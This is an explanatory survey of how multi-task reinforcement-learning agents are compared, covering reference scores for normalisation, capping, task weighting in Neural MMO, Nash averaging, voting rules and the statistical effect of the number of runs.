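Best-of-N, one of the training methods, trains a separate critic to predict the return that will follow a movement, and leaves the robot model's weights unchanged. At each decision, the robot model proposes 32 short sequences of movements, and the robot carries out the one with the highest predicted return. Because only the critic learns, the amount of training is easy to count.

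With the same amount of data collected, one best-of-N run on 16 tasks needed 2.9 times fewer gradient steps than 16 single-task runs to reach a similar improvement. The single-task experts still had slightly higher success rates on average. The experts therefore have a narrow advantage in final success when data is held equal, but the generalist is clearly better when the budget is counted in gradient steps.

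Part of that saving comes from how Korniak and colleagues set the number of updates. A single-task run had 10,000 critic updates per round, and a multi-task run had 50,000, however many tasks it covered. Over ten rounds, 16 experts therefore make 1.6 million updates and the generalist makes 500,000, a ratio of 3.2, which is close to the 2.9 measured at similar performance. The generalist would make more updates than four experts (500,000 against 400,000) but only about one-thirteenth as many as 64 experts, so the factor of 2.9 is specific to 16 tasks.

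The experts' lead was larger on LIBERO, a suite of robot tasks with less in common, where best-of-N trained on 64 tasks hardly improved on the starting model. The small number of updates per task may be one reason, although Korniak and colleagues found in smaller experiments that more updates sometimes made results worse. They point instead to how loosely the tasks are related, so task similarity seems to matter here much as it does in games.

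The comparison also depends on whether the budget has to cover future tasks. Single-task training on MolmoSpaces made the robot worse than the starting model at picking up objects it had not trained on. Training on many tasks with methods that use a critic raised success by up to 39 percentage points on new objects and 58 points on familiar objects in new scenes. The variety of training mattered as well as the amount. Training on one object in 16 scenes hardly helped with new objects, but training on eight objects, each in a single scene, did help.

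The same training that improved performance on the practised tasks also produced these gains, so the generalist handled some new tasks without further training, whereas an expert would need another run for each. On LIBERO, however, training on as many as 64 tasks did not improve performance on the 25 tasks that Korniak and colleagues had held out.

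## Choosing what counts as 0 and 100 in a normalised score

Even when two agents have had the same training budget, the choice of reference scores can decide which of them comes out ahead. Suppose random play scores r on a task and a reference player scores h. If agents A and B score a and b, the difference between their average normalised scores over N tasks is

(1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> (a<sub>i</sub> − b<sub>i</sub>) / (h<sub>i</sub> − r<sub>i</sub>)

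Each raw point on a task therefore counts in proportion to 1/(h − r), so a task gets more weight when its reference player is weak. Boxing supplied most of the lead that Nauman and colleagues found for their generalist on 26 Atari games. Its human score is 12.1 and its random score is 0.1. If the human had scored 24.1, each point in Boxing would have counted half as much, and the same play from both agents would have given the generalist a lead of about 0.11 instead of 0.18.

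### Human testers and world records

Most Atari papers put random play at 0 and a human games tester at 1, as Mnih and colleagues did for DQN. The random score is what an agent can get without learning anything, and the human score is a comparison that readers understand.

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, call the tester's scores a "beginner" baseline and propose using the human world record as 100% instead. They found records for 58 of the 61 games they used. On the usual scale, those records have a median of about 4,400% and a mean of about 99,300%. Rainbow, a specialist that combines six improvements to DQN, had a median of about 200% on the usual scale but 4.2% against the world records, and it beat the record in only two games.

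World records are a harsh reference, though, because a record is one person's best game, while an agent's score is usually an average over many games. The record holders also played for several hours, whereas most published evaluations stop the agent after half an hour. In easy games such as Atlantis, where a good agent never dies, the score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed, so a record there partly reflects how long the person played.

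Toromanoff and colleagues therefore let agents play for up to 100 hours, but end the game if an agent goes five minutes without a reward. When they retrained Rainbow under stricter rules, it beat no records in five minutes of play, one in 30 minutes and three with no time limit. When they compute a mean, they also cap scores at 200% of the record in games that can go on forever.

Two later works took up the idea. *GDI* (2021), which presents another Atari agent, agrees that claims of superhuman play based on the usual human baseline are misleading, and *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) adds further measures that use world records. But Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) still use the old baseline in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, taking their human and random scores from the Agent57 paper and describing a score of 1 as human level.

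"Human level" has meant different things on Atari. For DQN, it meant at least 75% of the tester's score on a particular game. The PopArt generalist's median of 110.7% means it beat the human reference on at least half of the 57 games, while Agent57 beat it on all of them. Derstroff and colleagues apply the term to an interquartile mean over 13 games. Their agent, ORBiT, which receives the positions of objects relative to the player's character, scored 1.10. The same network scored only 0.54 with ordinary screen coordinates. An agent with a median or interquartile mean above 1 (100%) can still play some games far worse than the tester, and none of these results shows that an agent can match a skilled player.

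### Success thresholds

A success threshold needs no reference player. Success rates on Meta-World and progress scores in Neural MMO already run from 0 to 1. For their humanoid tasks, Nauman and colleagues use the success scores that the suite's designers set, 700 for walking and 1,200 for getting through a maze.

The choice of zero still affects the score. In the crawling task, random play collects about 273 of the 700 points needed for success. The main text of the BRC paper describes dividing the return by the success score, which would give random play 0.39. The formula in the appendix subtracts the random score first, which gives random play 0. An agent with a return of 486, halfway between random play and success, would get 0.69 by the first method and 0.50 by the second.

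Subtracting the random score can also mislead when random play earns heavy penalties. In a pushing task, the random score is −526.8 and the success score is 700, so a return of 0 normalises to 0.43. An agent might reach that score by learning to avoid penalties, without coming close to completing the task.

In their overall comparison across 171 tasks, Nauman and colleagues also average success rates together with returns divided by 1,000 and returns measured against a success score. A score of 0.5 can therefore mean that a robot arm succeeded in half of its attempts or that a simulated dog collected half of the available reward on a typical run. Both are reasonable measures of progress, but there is no particular reason to treat them as equal.

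### Other agents as the reference

When no human scores are available, a trained agent's score can set the top of the scale instead. In *Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Narendra, Maribjonov and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms to pick up cubes, put them down and open a cabinet. They set random play at 0 and an "expert or single-task upper bound" at 1, limited scores to that range, and multiplied them by 1,000.

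The upper cut-off is a problem when comparing generalists with specialists. Suppose the specialist is the reference, and a generalist normalises to 1.5 on one task and 0.8 on another. Its average is 1.15 without the cut-off and 0.9 with it. With the cut-off, the generalist's average can't exceed 1, so it can at best tie with the specialist, however much it gains from positive transfer.

In *SACHI*, Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026) take both reference points from their own experiments, which compare a new method for coordinating teams of agents with 12 existing methods on five tasks. On each task, the worst existing method gets 0 and the best gets 1. They don't use the new method to set these points, so it can score above 1. This works with any reward scale and needs no human or random scores.

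But one very poor method can raise the other methods' scores. In one task, two agents must each find a landmark that only the other agent knows. The worst existing method, QPLEX, averaged −65.7 and the best, DCG, averaged −27.3. MAPPO averaged −34.6, so it gets about 0.81. It would get 0.69 if QPLEX were left out, and 0.51 if the second-worst method were left out too. QPLEX's results also varied widely from run to run, so repeating the experiment could easily change the zero point.

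Including a poor method also makes the good methods look closer together. SACHI averaged −25.4, which puts it about 0.05 ahead of DCG on this scale. Without the two worst methods, the lead would be 0.13, and the task would have more influence on the overall average. These scores are useful within one paper, but they can't be compared with scores from a paper that tested different methods.

An agent can even serve as its own reference. To measure robustness, Derstroff and colleagues changed the games after training and calculated how much of its original score each agent kept:

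retained performance = (altered − minimum) / (original − minimum)

The minimum is the lowest possible return. ORBiT lost only 4% of its score, while the same network with screen coordinates lost 30%. The normalised score is a sensible measure of robustness but a poor measure of skill. For example, if the minimum is 0, an agent that drops from 1,000 points to 700 gets 0.7, while one that scores 100 points in both versions gets 1.

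### Capping scores at the human level

Espeholt and colleagues cap each normalised score on DMLab-30 at 1 to emphasise solving many tasks over becoming superhuman at one. Two of the 30 levels show how much difference the cap can make. In one, the agent must select an object from a written description, and in the other it explores a large outdoor map that never changes.

| | Described object | Fixed large map |
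|---|---|---|
| Human score | 389.5 | 36.9 |
| Random score | −0.1 | 2.2 |
| Specialist's score | 324.6 | 34.7 |
| Generalist's score | 593.1 | 12.2 |
| Specialist, normalised | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Generalist, normalised | 1.52 | 0.29 |
| Generalist, capped | 1.00 | 0.29 |

Without the cap, the generalist averages 0.91 on these two levels and the specialists average 0.89. The cap lowers the generalist's average to 0.64 and leaves the specialists' average at 0.89. This reverses the ranking because the generalist loses the part of its first-level score above the cap but keeps its poor result on the second level.

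Over the whole suite, the cap also lowers the generalist's average more than the specialists', because the generalist beat the human score on three levels and the specialists beat it on one. Without the cap, the generalist would average 52.8% and the specialists 45.1%, so the generalist's lead would grow from 4.9 points to 7.7.

A cap makes most sense if the human score is close to the best anyone could achieve, or if doing better has no practical value. The human score for selecting described objects was evidently not close to the maximum, since the generalist exceeded it by 50%. The cap discards that margin, but it also prevents a high score on one level from hiding failures on others.

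The cap also affected training, because population-based training used the mean capped score to identify the best copies of the generalist. This favoured settings that improved scores on levels where the generalist was weak, and improvement beyond the human score did not raise the mean.

Normalised scores have no matching lower limit. On the level with randomly chosen instructions, the specialist scored −49.9 and random play scored −5.9, so the specialist's normalised score is −17%. If negative normalised scores counted as 0, as they do for Narendra and colleagues, the specialists' average would rise from 44.5% to about 45.0% and the generalist's would stay at 49.4%.

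### How a reference can reverse a ranking

Changing the reference agent can reverse a ranking, as capping can. Suppose agent A scores 10 on one task and 100 on another, while agent B scores 20 and 40. The table shows the results of using each agent in turn as the reference, without subtracting a random score.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| B divided by A | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| A divided by B | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

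The reference agent always averages 1, so B looks 20% better than A when A is the reference, but A looks 50% better than B when B is the reference. This happens because scoring twice as much as the reference adds 1 to the ratio, while scoring half as much subtracts only 0.5, so an agent with large wins and equally large losses averages more than 1.

The geometric mean avoids this problem. It multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root. If c is the reference score on each task, then

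(Π<sub>i</sub> a<sub>i</sub>/c<sub>i</sub>)<sup>1/n</sup> = (Π<sub>i</sub> a<sub>i</sub>)<sup>1/n</sup> / (Π<sub>i</sub> c<sub>i</sub>)<sup>1/n</sup>

Dividing scores by a reference agent's scores divides every agent's geometric mean by the same number, so the choice of reference can't change their order. A's geometric mean is √(10 × 100), or 31.6, and B's is √(20 × 40), or 28.3, so A is about 12% ahead whichever agent is the reference. Philip Fleming and John Wallace recommended the geometric mean for this reason in a 1986 article on summarising computer benchmark results.

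The geometric mean still depends on the zero point, however. If random play scores 8 on the first task and 0 on the second, subtracting those scores leaves A with 2 and 100 and B with 12 and 40. The geometric means are then 14.1 for A and 21.9 for B, which puts B ahead.

### A generalist as a percentage of its specialists

Researchers often report a generalist's score as a percentage of its specialists' scores, which makes the specialists the reference. When these percentages are averaged across games, the choice of reference can change which agent looks better. Parisotto and colleagues trained a student on eight Atari games, and its average score in each game came to a mean of 106% of its teachers', so it seems slightly better than they were. But if the student is the reference, the teachers average 139% of its scores. The geometric mean ranks the teachers higher with either reference, putting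 the student at 87% of their level and the teachers at 115% of the student's.

An average of 106% is not by itself evidence that a generalist has overtaken its specialists. A fair report would therefore also give the specialists' scores as a percentage of the generalist's, or use the geometric mean.

The problem is worse when a specialist has learned almost nothing. In the large laser-tag arena with three opponents, Espeholt and colleagues' specialist scored −0.1, random play scored −0.2 and the generalist scored 4.1. If random play counts as 0% and the specialist as 100%, the generalist gets 4,300%, which would add 143 percentage points to its average over all 30 levels. On the level with random instructions, the generalist did far better than the specialist but would get −165%, because the specialist scored below random play. On two other laser-tag levels, the specialist's published score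 equals the random score, so the calculation would divide by zero.

The geometric mean doesn't work in these cases either. A single zero makes the whole result zero, however well the agent does elsewhere, and negative scores can leave the mean without a meaningful value. Replacing zeros with a small number avoids a zero result, but the choice of number can determine which agent ranks higher. Suppose one agent scores 0.9 on nine tasks and 0 on a tenth, and another scores 0.5 on all ten. If 0.01 replaces the zero, the first agent wins 0.57 to 0.50. If 0.0001 replaces it, the first agent loses 0.36 to 0.50.

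For DMLab-30, it is safer to set 100 at the human score than at a specialist's score. The human score is at least 9.9 points above random play on every level, so the denominator is not close to zero even where a specialist fails.

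## Grouping tasks into categories and weighting them

After putting scores on a common scale, evaluators have to decide how much each task counts. A plain average gives the most weight to the kind of task that appears most often in the suite. On DMLab-30, for example, the IMPALA generalist led the specialists by 4.9 points when all 30 levels counted equally. If the seven types of level count equally instead, the lead shrinks to about 2.6 points (45.6% versus 43.0%). The plain average gives the eight maze-exploration levels, where the generalist was ahead, more than twice the total weight of the three terrain levels, where it was behind.

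### The 63 tasks of Neural MMO

Neural MMO's evaluation tasks come from the 2023 competition, and Choe and colleagues list them in six categories of very different sizes. The only survival task is to stay alive for all 1,024 ticks of an episode. The three combat tasks include killing 20 other players, and the two exploration tasks include reaching a particular tile. Each of the eight skill tasks requires level 10 in a different skill, such as fishing or alchemy. The five market tasks involve earning, saving or spending gold. The other 44 tasks require agents to harvest, consume or equip items.

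A task counts by the most progress the agent made on it at any point in the episode, from 0 to 1. The category score then gives each category an equal share of 100 points:

score = (100/6) Σ<sub>c</sub> (1/n<sub>c</sub>) Σ<sub>i in c</sub> m<sub>i</sub>

Here n<sub>c</sub> is the number of tasks in category c, and m<sub>i</sub> is the maximum progress on task i. The table compares the resulting weights with those of a flat average, in which every task is worth 100/63 points.

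| Category | Tasks | Points per task, category score | Points per task, flat average | Points for the whole category, flat average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 1 | 16.67 | 1.59 | 1.6 |
| Combat | 3 | 5.56 | 1.59 | 4.8 |
| Exploration | 2 | 8.33 | 1.59 | 3.2 |
| Skill | 8 | 2.08 | 1.59 | 12.7 |
| Item | 44 | 0.38 | 1.59 | 69.8 |
| Market | 5 | 3.33 | 1.59 | 7.9 |

Suppose one agent only survives to the end, while another only completes half the item tasks. The survivor leads the item collector 16.7 points to 8.3 when scored by category, but trails 1.6 to 34.9 under a flat average. The example is a little unfair to the collector, because an agent has to live for a while to collect anything. If the collector also lasted half the episode on the survival task, it would earn another 8.3 points by category and tie with the survivor.

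The best argument for categories is that many of the item tasks overlap. Each of 14 kinds of item has one task for equipping an item of level 1 or higher and another for equipping one of level 3 or higher, so completing the second also completes the first. These 28 tasks make up 44% of the unweighted average. However, a single survival task makes up a sixth of the category score.

Another reasonable way to group the suite's 63 tasks is by the 12 short functions that define them, such as one for equipping an item and one for reaching a skill level. If each function counted equally, the survivor would get 8.3 points. The collector would get 16.7 if it completed half of each kind of item task, which would put it ahead again. This grouping has oddities too, since killing players, exploring and buying items would share a group only because the code for all three counts events.

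The weights could also affect the comparison between specialists and generalists. Choe and colleagues found that their generalist and their multi-task specialist roughly tied on completion rate. Survival and combat together carry only 6% of the weight in that measure, but a third in the category score. The generalist had also practised Survival and Team Battle, so if that practice mainly improved survival and combat, the generalist could lead on the category score despite the tie on completion rate.

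### Partial progress and completed tasks

The category score also differs from the completion rate in giving credit for partial progress. One market task is to hold 100 gold. An agent that saves 80 and then spends it still gets 0.8, because the score uses its maximum progress, but it has not completed the task. An agent that got halfway on every task and finished none would have a category score of 50 and a completion rate of zero. When the two measures disagree, the cause could be either the weights or the credit for partial progress. An evaluator could separate these effects by also reporting an unweighted average of progress across tasks.

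*Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Choe, Suárez and colleagues, 2025) reports that one entrant, "Mori", designed rewards to keep agents alive and tried to raise a metric called TotalScore. Near the end of the contest, Mori discovered that entrants were ranked by the number of tasks completed. A second set of rewards raised TotalScore by about 10% but came too late to affect the official result, which was fourth place with a completion rate of 10.6%.

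The competition report does not define TotalScore. If it was the category score, rewarding survival was a sensible plan, because the survival task was worth 16.7 points. The same plan could have been a poor one if TotalScore was a count of completed tasks, in which the survival task was worth only about 1.6 points.

### How far the categories measure different abilities

Equal weights for categories make the most sense if each category measures a different ability. The competition provides some evidence that they don't. Across 86 submissions, the competition report found a correlation of 0.91 between an agent's rank by average lifespan and its rank by tasks completed. Lifespan rank therefore accounts for about 83% (0.91²) of the variation in completion rank, even though only one of the 63 tasks is about survival.

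One explanation is that an agent must stay alive to do nearly everything else, such as fishing or trading. If so, the category score counts survival both directly and through every task that takes time. Another explanation is that the submissions varied widely in overall quality, and a badly trained network both dies early and completes few tasks. In that case, the correlation might be much weaker among the best entries. Either explanation could hold whether or not, say, combat and market scores rise together. Testing that would require a separate score in each category for each submission.

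If agents that are strong in one ability tend to be strong in the others, most reasonable weightings would rank agents in a similar order, so the choice of weights matters less than the example of the survivor and the collector suggests. The weights matter most for agents with unusual strengths, and specialists are more likely to have these.

Evaluators can also leave the category scores separate. Osband and colleagues at DeepMind did this in bsuite (2019), a collection of small experiments for reinforcement-learning agents. They label each experiment with one or more of seven capabilities, including memory, exploration, robustness to noise and credit assignment (working out which earlier action led to a reward). Each agent gets seven scores, so a reader can see, for example, that it explores well but has a poor memory. The scores overlap somewhat because some experiments have several labels.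 If two agents each lead on some capabilities, readers still have to decide how much each capability matters before they can say which agent is better overall.

### Grouping Atari games by results

Researchers can also group tasks by how well agents do on them. In *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lim, Sha and colleagues (2026) did this for the 26 Atari games in a benchmark that allows about two hours of play per game. They averaged the human-normalised scores of four agents that learn a model of the game, including DreamerV3 and STORM. The 13 games with the highest averages, about 0.75 or above, became the "Agent-Optimal" group, and the other 13 became the "Human-Optimal" group. The "Agent-Optimal" label is loose, because the agents' average was below human level in three of the games in that group.

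The split shows an imbalance that the overall mean hides. DIAMOND, another agent that learns a model, had the best overall mean of the earlier agents, 1.46, but scored worst of them on the Human-Optimal games. Its mean on the Agent-Optimal games was 21 times its mean on the Human-Optimal games. These figures imply means of about 2.8 on the Agent-Optimal half of the suite and 0.13 on the Human-Optimal half.

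Lim and colleagues propose combining the two group means, AO and HO, with a harmonic mean:

Sym-HNS = 2 × AO × HO / (AO + HO)

Under this formula, an agent with group means of 1 and 10 scores 1.8, while one with 5.5 in both groups scores 5.5, although their ordinary averages are equal. DIAMOND scores about 0.25. Lim and colleagues also built JEDI, which runs the same kind of model on a compressed version of the screen. JEDI has a lower overall mean than DIAMOND, 1.36 against 1.46, but the best Sym-HNS of the agents compared. It was also the first of these agents to beat the human score in Bank Heist, one of the Human-Optimal games.

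The groups differ in ways that may explain the gap. Seven of the Human-Optimal games involve shooting or a similar ranged weapon, compared with two of the others. The Human-Optimal games also have more available actions, averaging 14 compared with 11. In Bank Heist, DIAMOND often blew itself up with dynamite, while JEDI learned not to use it.

Some of the gap comes from how Lim and colleagues formed the groups. If they sort games by agents' scores, those agents will necessarily do better in the higher-scoring group. DIAMOND and JEDI provide a fairer test because their scores were not used to form the groups. Weak human reference scores, like the one in Boxing, also widen the gap.

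The harmonic mean also weights HO and AO unequally. For small improvements, a one-point gain in HO raises the mean (AO/HO)² times as much as a one-point gain in AO. For DIAMOND, that is 21², or about 440 times as much. This keeps high scores on strong games from masking low scores on weak ones, but further progress on the strong games adds almost nothing to the mean.

### Nash averaging

In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) proposed Nash averaging, a method that uses the results to set the weights. They were concerned that designers can bias a suite, deliberately or not, by including several versions of the same task. Their example has three agents and three tasks, then adds a fourth task that nearly copies the third. The last column of the table gives the Nash averaging ratings for this example.

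| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Near-copy of task 3 | Average of three | Average of four | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 77 | 86 | 83.75 | 85.06 |
| B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85 | 84.75 | 85.00 |
| C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 98 | 84 | 87.50 | 85.06 |

Adding the near-copy reverses the order of the plain averages, from A, B, C to C, B, A. Nash averaging avoids this by treating the table of scores as a game between two players, where one chooses a mixture of agents to get a high score and the other chooses a mixture of tasks to keep the score low. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own mixture, and the second player's mixture gives the task weights. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the weight most evenly.

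In this example the equilibrium puts about 70% of the weight on task 1 and 30% on task 3. A and C tie, just ahead of B. The near-copy gets no weight, so adding it changes nothing. An exact copy would share the 30% with task 3, and the ratings would also stay the same. But the general guarantee covers only exact copies, and Balduzzi and colleagues show that a tiny change in the scores can make the equilibrium jump. In one of their examples, an agent falls from a three-way tie for first place to a clear last.

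The example also shows a drawback. Task 2 gets no weight, even though it isn't a copy of another task, because the second player can keep scores lower without it. The same thing happens on a larger scale with Atari. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) rescaled each game's scores to run from 0 to 1 and applied Nash averaging to eight agents on 54 games. All the weight went to Assault, Boxing, Breakout and Venture, and four agents tied for first. When they added a random player and a human, Breakout was the only one of those games to keep any weight, and the rest went to Asterix, Gopher and Montezuma's Revenge. The human also replaced one of the four agents in the tie.

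Balduzzi and colleagues also found a human among the players tied for first when they rated 20 players on 54 games. They concluded that agents had not yet truly surpassed humans, and that the suite contains too many games that suit agents. The result shows that human players had strengths the agents lacked. But the tie is weak evidence of equal skill, because the method always gives every player in the equilibrium mixture the same rating.

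Nash averaging would be difficult to use on Neural MMO's 63 tasks. If every agent made zero progress on one task, the second player could put all the weight on that task, and all the agents would tie at zero. The evaluator would have to remove such tasks first, which requires some of the judgement the method was meant to avoid. *Deviation Ratings* (2025), which presents a rival method, also notes that earlier extensions of Nash averaging to games with many players lose its guarantee of protection against copies.

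### Treating tasks as voters

Lanctot and colleagues prefer to treat each task as a voter that ranks the agents, and they combine the rankings with a voting rule. Because the method compares scores only within a task, it needs no human reference or normalisation, and a game with very large scores has no more influence than any other.

They tested nine rules. Plurality counts only first places. The Borda count gives an agent one point for every agent ranked below it on each task. Other rules compare agents in pairs and always choose the Condorcet winner, if there is one. This is the agent that wins more tasks than it loses against each of the others. There may be no such agent, because majorities can form a cycle. If one task ranks the agents A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two tasks to one.

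Lanctot and colleagues favour a rule called maximal lotteries, which can handle such circles. Let M(x, y) be the number of tasks on which agent x beats agent y, minus the number on which y beats x. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities p for choosing an agent that no other set of probabilities q can beat on average:

Σ<sub>x</sub> Σ<sub>y</sub> p(x) M(x, y) q(y) ≥ 0 for every q

It gives each agent in the circle above a probability of one third, and it gives a Condorcet winner a probability of 1. To rank all the agents, Lanctot and colleagues remove the winners and repeat the calculation with the rest. Adding near-identical versions of an agent doesn't disturb the result, which is useful when a research team submits several variants of one design. The method is mathematically close to Nash averaging. The main difference is that the table contains margins of victory between agents instead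 of scores on tasks, so every task contributes.

All nine rules ranked Rainbow first among the eight Atari agents. Only one agent, A3C, changed its position relative to the others, coming anywhere from second to fifth. It did best under plurality because it came first in many games. It was also the only one of the eight not based on DQN. The rankings were therefore quite robust to the choice of voting rule, even though no two of the 54 games ranked the eight agents in the same order. (That is less surprising than it sounds, since eight agents can finish in 40,320 different orders.)

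Voting can also be applied to games with many players, by treating each game as a voter. Lanctot and colleagues used records of 31,049 seven-player games of Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, to predict how people would finish in games held back for testing. Some voting rules predicted the results better than Elo, but the Borda count did worse. A similar test could be run on Neural MMO's minigames, whose published ratings are based on Elo.

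Voting still requires a choice of task weights. In the near-copy example, A beats both B and C by two tasks to one, but adding the near-copy ties every pair at two tasks each. Lanctot and colleagues accept this deliberately, because a rule that ignores copies of a task also prevents the evaluator from making one task count more than another. With one vote per task on Neural MMO, the 44 item tasks would make up 70% of the votes, and the item collector would beat the survivor on 22 tasks, lose on one and tie on 40. If one vote were divided among the tasks in each category, the survivor would win by 1 vote to 0.5, as it does in the category score.

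Rankings also discard the size of each win, as do the Elo ratings for Neural MMO. Lanctot and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded scores may contain useful information.

### Diversity against stability

Voting also has a limit that no choice of weights can remove. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with at least three candidates, no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into one consistent overall ranking while meeting three conditions. If all voters prefer A to B, the overall ranking must place A above B. Their overall order must depend only on how voters rank those two. No single voter may always decide the outcome.

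In practice, evaluators often give up the second condition. Suppose agent A beats agent B on three tasks and loses to it on two, so A leads. A weak agent, C, is then added, and it comes last on the first three tasks and between B and A on the other two. The Borda count now gives A 6 points, B 7 and C 2, so B leads even though A's and B's task scores haven't changed. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), which applies voting rules to machine-learning benchmarks, acknowledges the same problem for public leaderboards. Including an old baseline could therefore determine whether a specialist or a generalist ranks first.

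Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, studied how common such instability is in cardinal benchmarks, which combine scores, and ordinal benchmarks, which combine rankings. They measured each benchmark's diversity, meaning how much the rankings differ between its tasks, and its sensitivity to changes that ought not to matter. Their software package, *BenchBench* (Social Foundations of Computation, 2024), gives adding weak models and altering a metric in an irrelevant way as examples of such changes. Across seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks, they found that the more diverse ones were also more sensitive.

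If all tasks rank the agents identically, the weights cannot change the order, but one task would have been enough. Each task adds information when the tasks disagree sharply, but the overall order then depends on their weights. A suite broad enough to test a generalist properly therefore also leaves the generalist's overall rank most open to dispute. The 0.91 correlation in Neural MMO suggests that the ranking of the 2023 submissions is fairly stable, but also that the 63 tasks may measure fewer abilities than their number implies.

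Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Beyond Arrow*. Arrow's theorem requires a rule that works for every possible set of rankings, and real benchmarks may never produce the troublesome ones. One sufficient condition is that the rankings are single-peaked, meaning that the agents can be arranged in a line so that each voter ranks one agent highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it on either side. With an odd number of voters and no ties, simple majority comparisons then give a consistent ranking, and adding another agent can't change the order of the existing ones as long as the rankings remain single-peaked.

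Gordienko and colleagues tested this on language models that answered questions in 57 subjects. They treated measures such as accuracy, speed and answer length as the voters, rather than tasks. In 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and measures, or 41%, the rankings were single-peaked in every subject. But when they searched among sets of three measures, they found majority circles in 51 of the 57 subjects, so single-peaked rankings are common but not dependable.

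These results don't show whether game suites have this structure, but evaluators could check. The condition is demanding, because with eight agents any particular line allows only 128 of the 40,320 possible orders. It might hold if agents ranged from cautious to aggressive and each task favoured a particular level of caution. It would be less likely to hold for specialists that each excel at a different game.

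## Averages, medians and chance differences

Even with the scales and weights settled, the choice of summary statistic can change which agent ranks first. On 26 Atari games, for instance, ScaleZero had a higher mean score than its specialists but a lower median. The invented scores below show how such disagreements arise. Agents A and B each trained once on eight games, and their scores are scaled so that random play is 0 and the human reference is 1.

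| Game | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 12.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

The median is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth scores. The interquartile mean (IQM) leaves out the lowest quarter and the highest quarter of the scores, here two at each end, and averages the rest. For A that gives (0.2 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0)/4 = 0.70. The optimality gap is the average shortfall from a target, usually 1:

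gap = (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> max(0, 1 − x<sub>i</sub>)

A score above the target counts as no shortfall, so A's gap is (1 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.1)/8 = 0.40.

| Statistic | A | B | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 0.85 | A |
| Median | 0.80 | 0.70 | A |
| IQM | 0.70 | 0.75 | B |
| Optimality gap (lower is better) | 0.40 | 0.24 | B |

### What each statistic ignores

A's mean depends almost entirely on game 8. Without that game, A would average 0.57 and B 0.74. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) names Breakout, Boxing and Krull as the Atari games that inflate means in this way.

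The median doesn't reflect how badly an agent does on its weaker tasks. If A also scored 0 on game 3, its median would still be 0.80, while its IQM would fall to 0.65. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, object to the median because it can stay the same even when an agent scores zero on nearly half the tasks. They recommend the IQM, which is less affected by extreme scores than the mean but still averages half the data. When there are several runs per task, they pool the scores from all runs and tasks before dropping the top and bottom quarters.

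Lim and colleagues object that the IQM then drops whole tasks, not just unusual runs. They looked at agents with five runs on each of 26 Atari games. Almost all the runs on Boxing, Crazy Climber and Krull fell in the top quarter, and almost all those on Private Eye, Seaquest and Freeway fell in the bottom quarter. A researcher could improve an agent on its worst games and see no change in the IQM. In the invented example, A could improve from 0 to 0.2 on games 1 and 2, and its IQM would stay at 0.70.

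This objection is serious for comparisons between generalists and specialists. A generalist's most interesting gain may be on a task where the specialist learned nothing, as on the laser tag levels of DMLab-30, and the IQM can leave out that task. The optimality gap includes it but ignores everything above the target, so A's gap would stay the same if its score on game 8 fell from 12 to 1. The two statistics together are more informative than either alone.

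Agarwal and colleagues also suggest using the probability of improvement, the chance that one agent beats another on a randomly chosen task. They compare every run of the first agent with every run of the second on the same task, count a tie as half a win, and average over tasks. The size of each win doesn't affect the result. A beats B on four of the eight games and ties on one, so its probability of improvement is 4.5/8, or 0.56. On Procgen, they found that several published improvements had a probability of only 50–70%, and one algorithm had a 40–50% chance of beating the method it was supposed to improve on.

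A performance profile keeps more of the information by plotting, for every threshold τ, the fraction of scores above τ. At τ = 0.5, the fraction is 5/8 for A and 7/8 for B. At τ = 0.8, it is 4/8 for A and 3/8 for B, so the two curves cross. If one agent's curve were never below the other's, its mean, median and IQM would all be at least as high. The profile doesn't show which task each score came from. Lim and colleagues also complain that the usual plot gives most of its space to very high scores, which makes differences among the low ones hard to see.

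### How more runs changed the conclusions

All of these statistics also depend on luck, because each training run starts from random weights and explores partly at random. Agarwal and colleagues measured the effect on Atari 100k, the 26-game benchmark that Lim and colleagues also used. Earlier papers had mostly used three or five runs, but Agarwal and colleagues trained five published algorithms, plus a variant of one of them, 100 times on every game, for a total of 15,600 runs. They then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from the 100 and recomputed the median to see what a team with only a few runs might have reported.

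The medians varied so much that some published comparisons were probably wrong. An algorithm called OTR had a higher published median than one called DER, but the larger experiment suggests that DER may be better. A third algorithm, SPR, had a lead over DER that was not statistically significant with 5 to 15 runs but became significant with more.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the median on this benchmark needs 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that researchers in the field tended to think were enough. Even with 100 runs each, the medians of two separate sets of SPR runs could differ by 20%. The IQM needed far fewer runs than the median to detect the same improvement. It was also less biased. Going from 3 runs to 100 changed SPR's expected median by 0.05 and its expected IQM by only 0.006.

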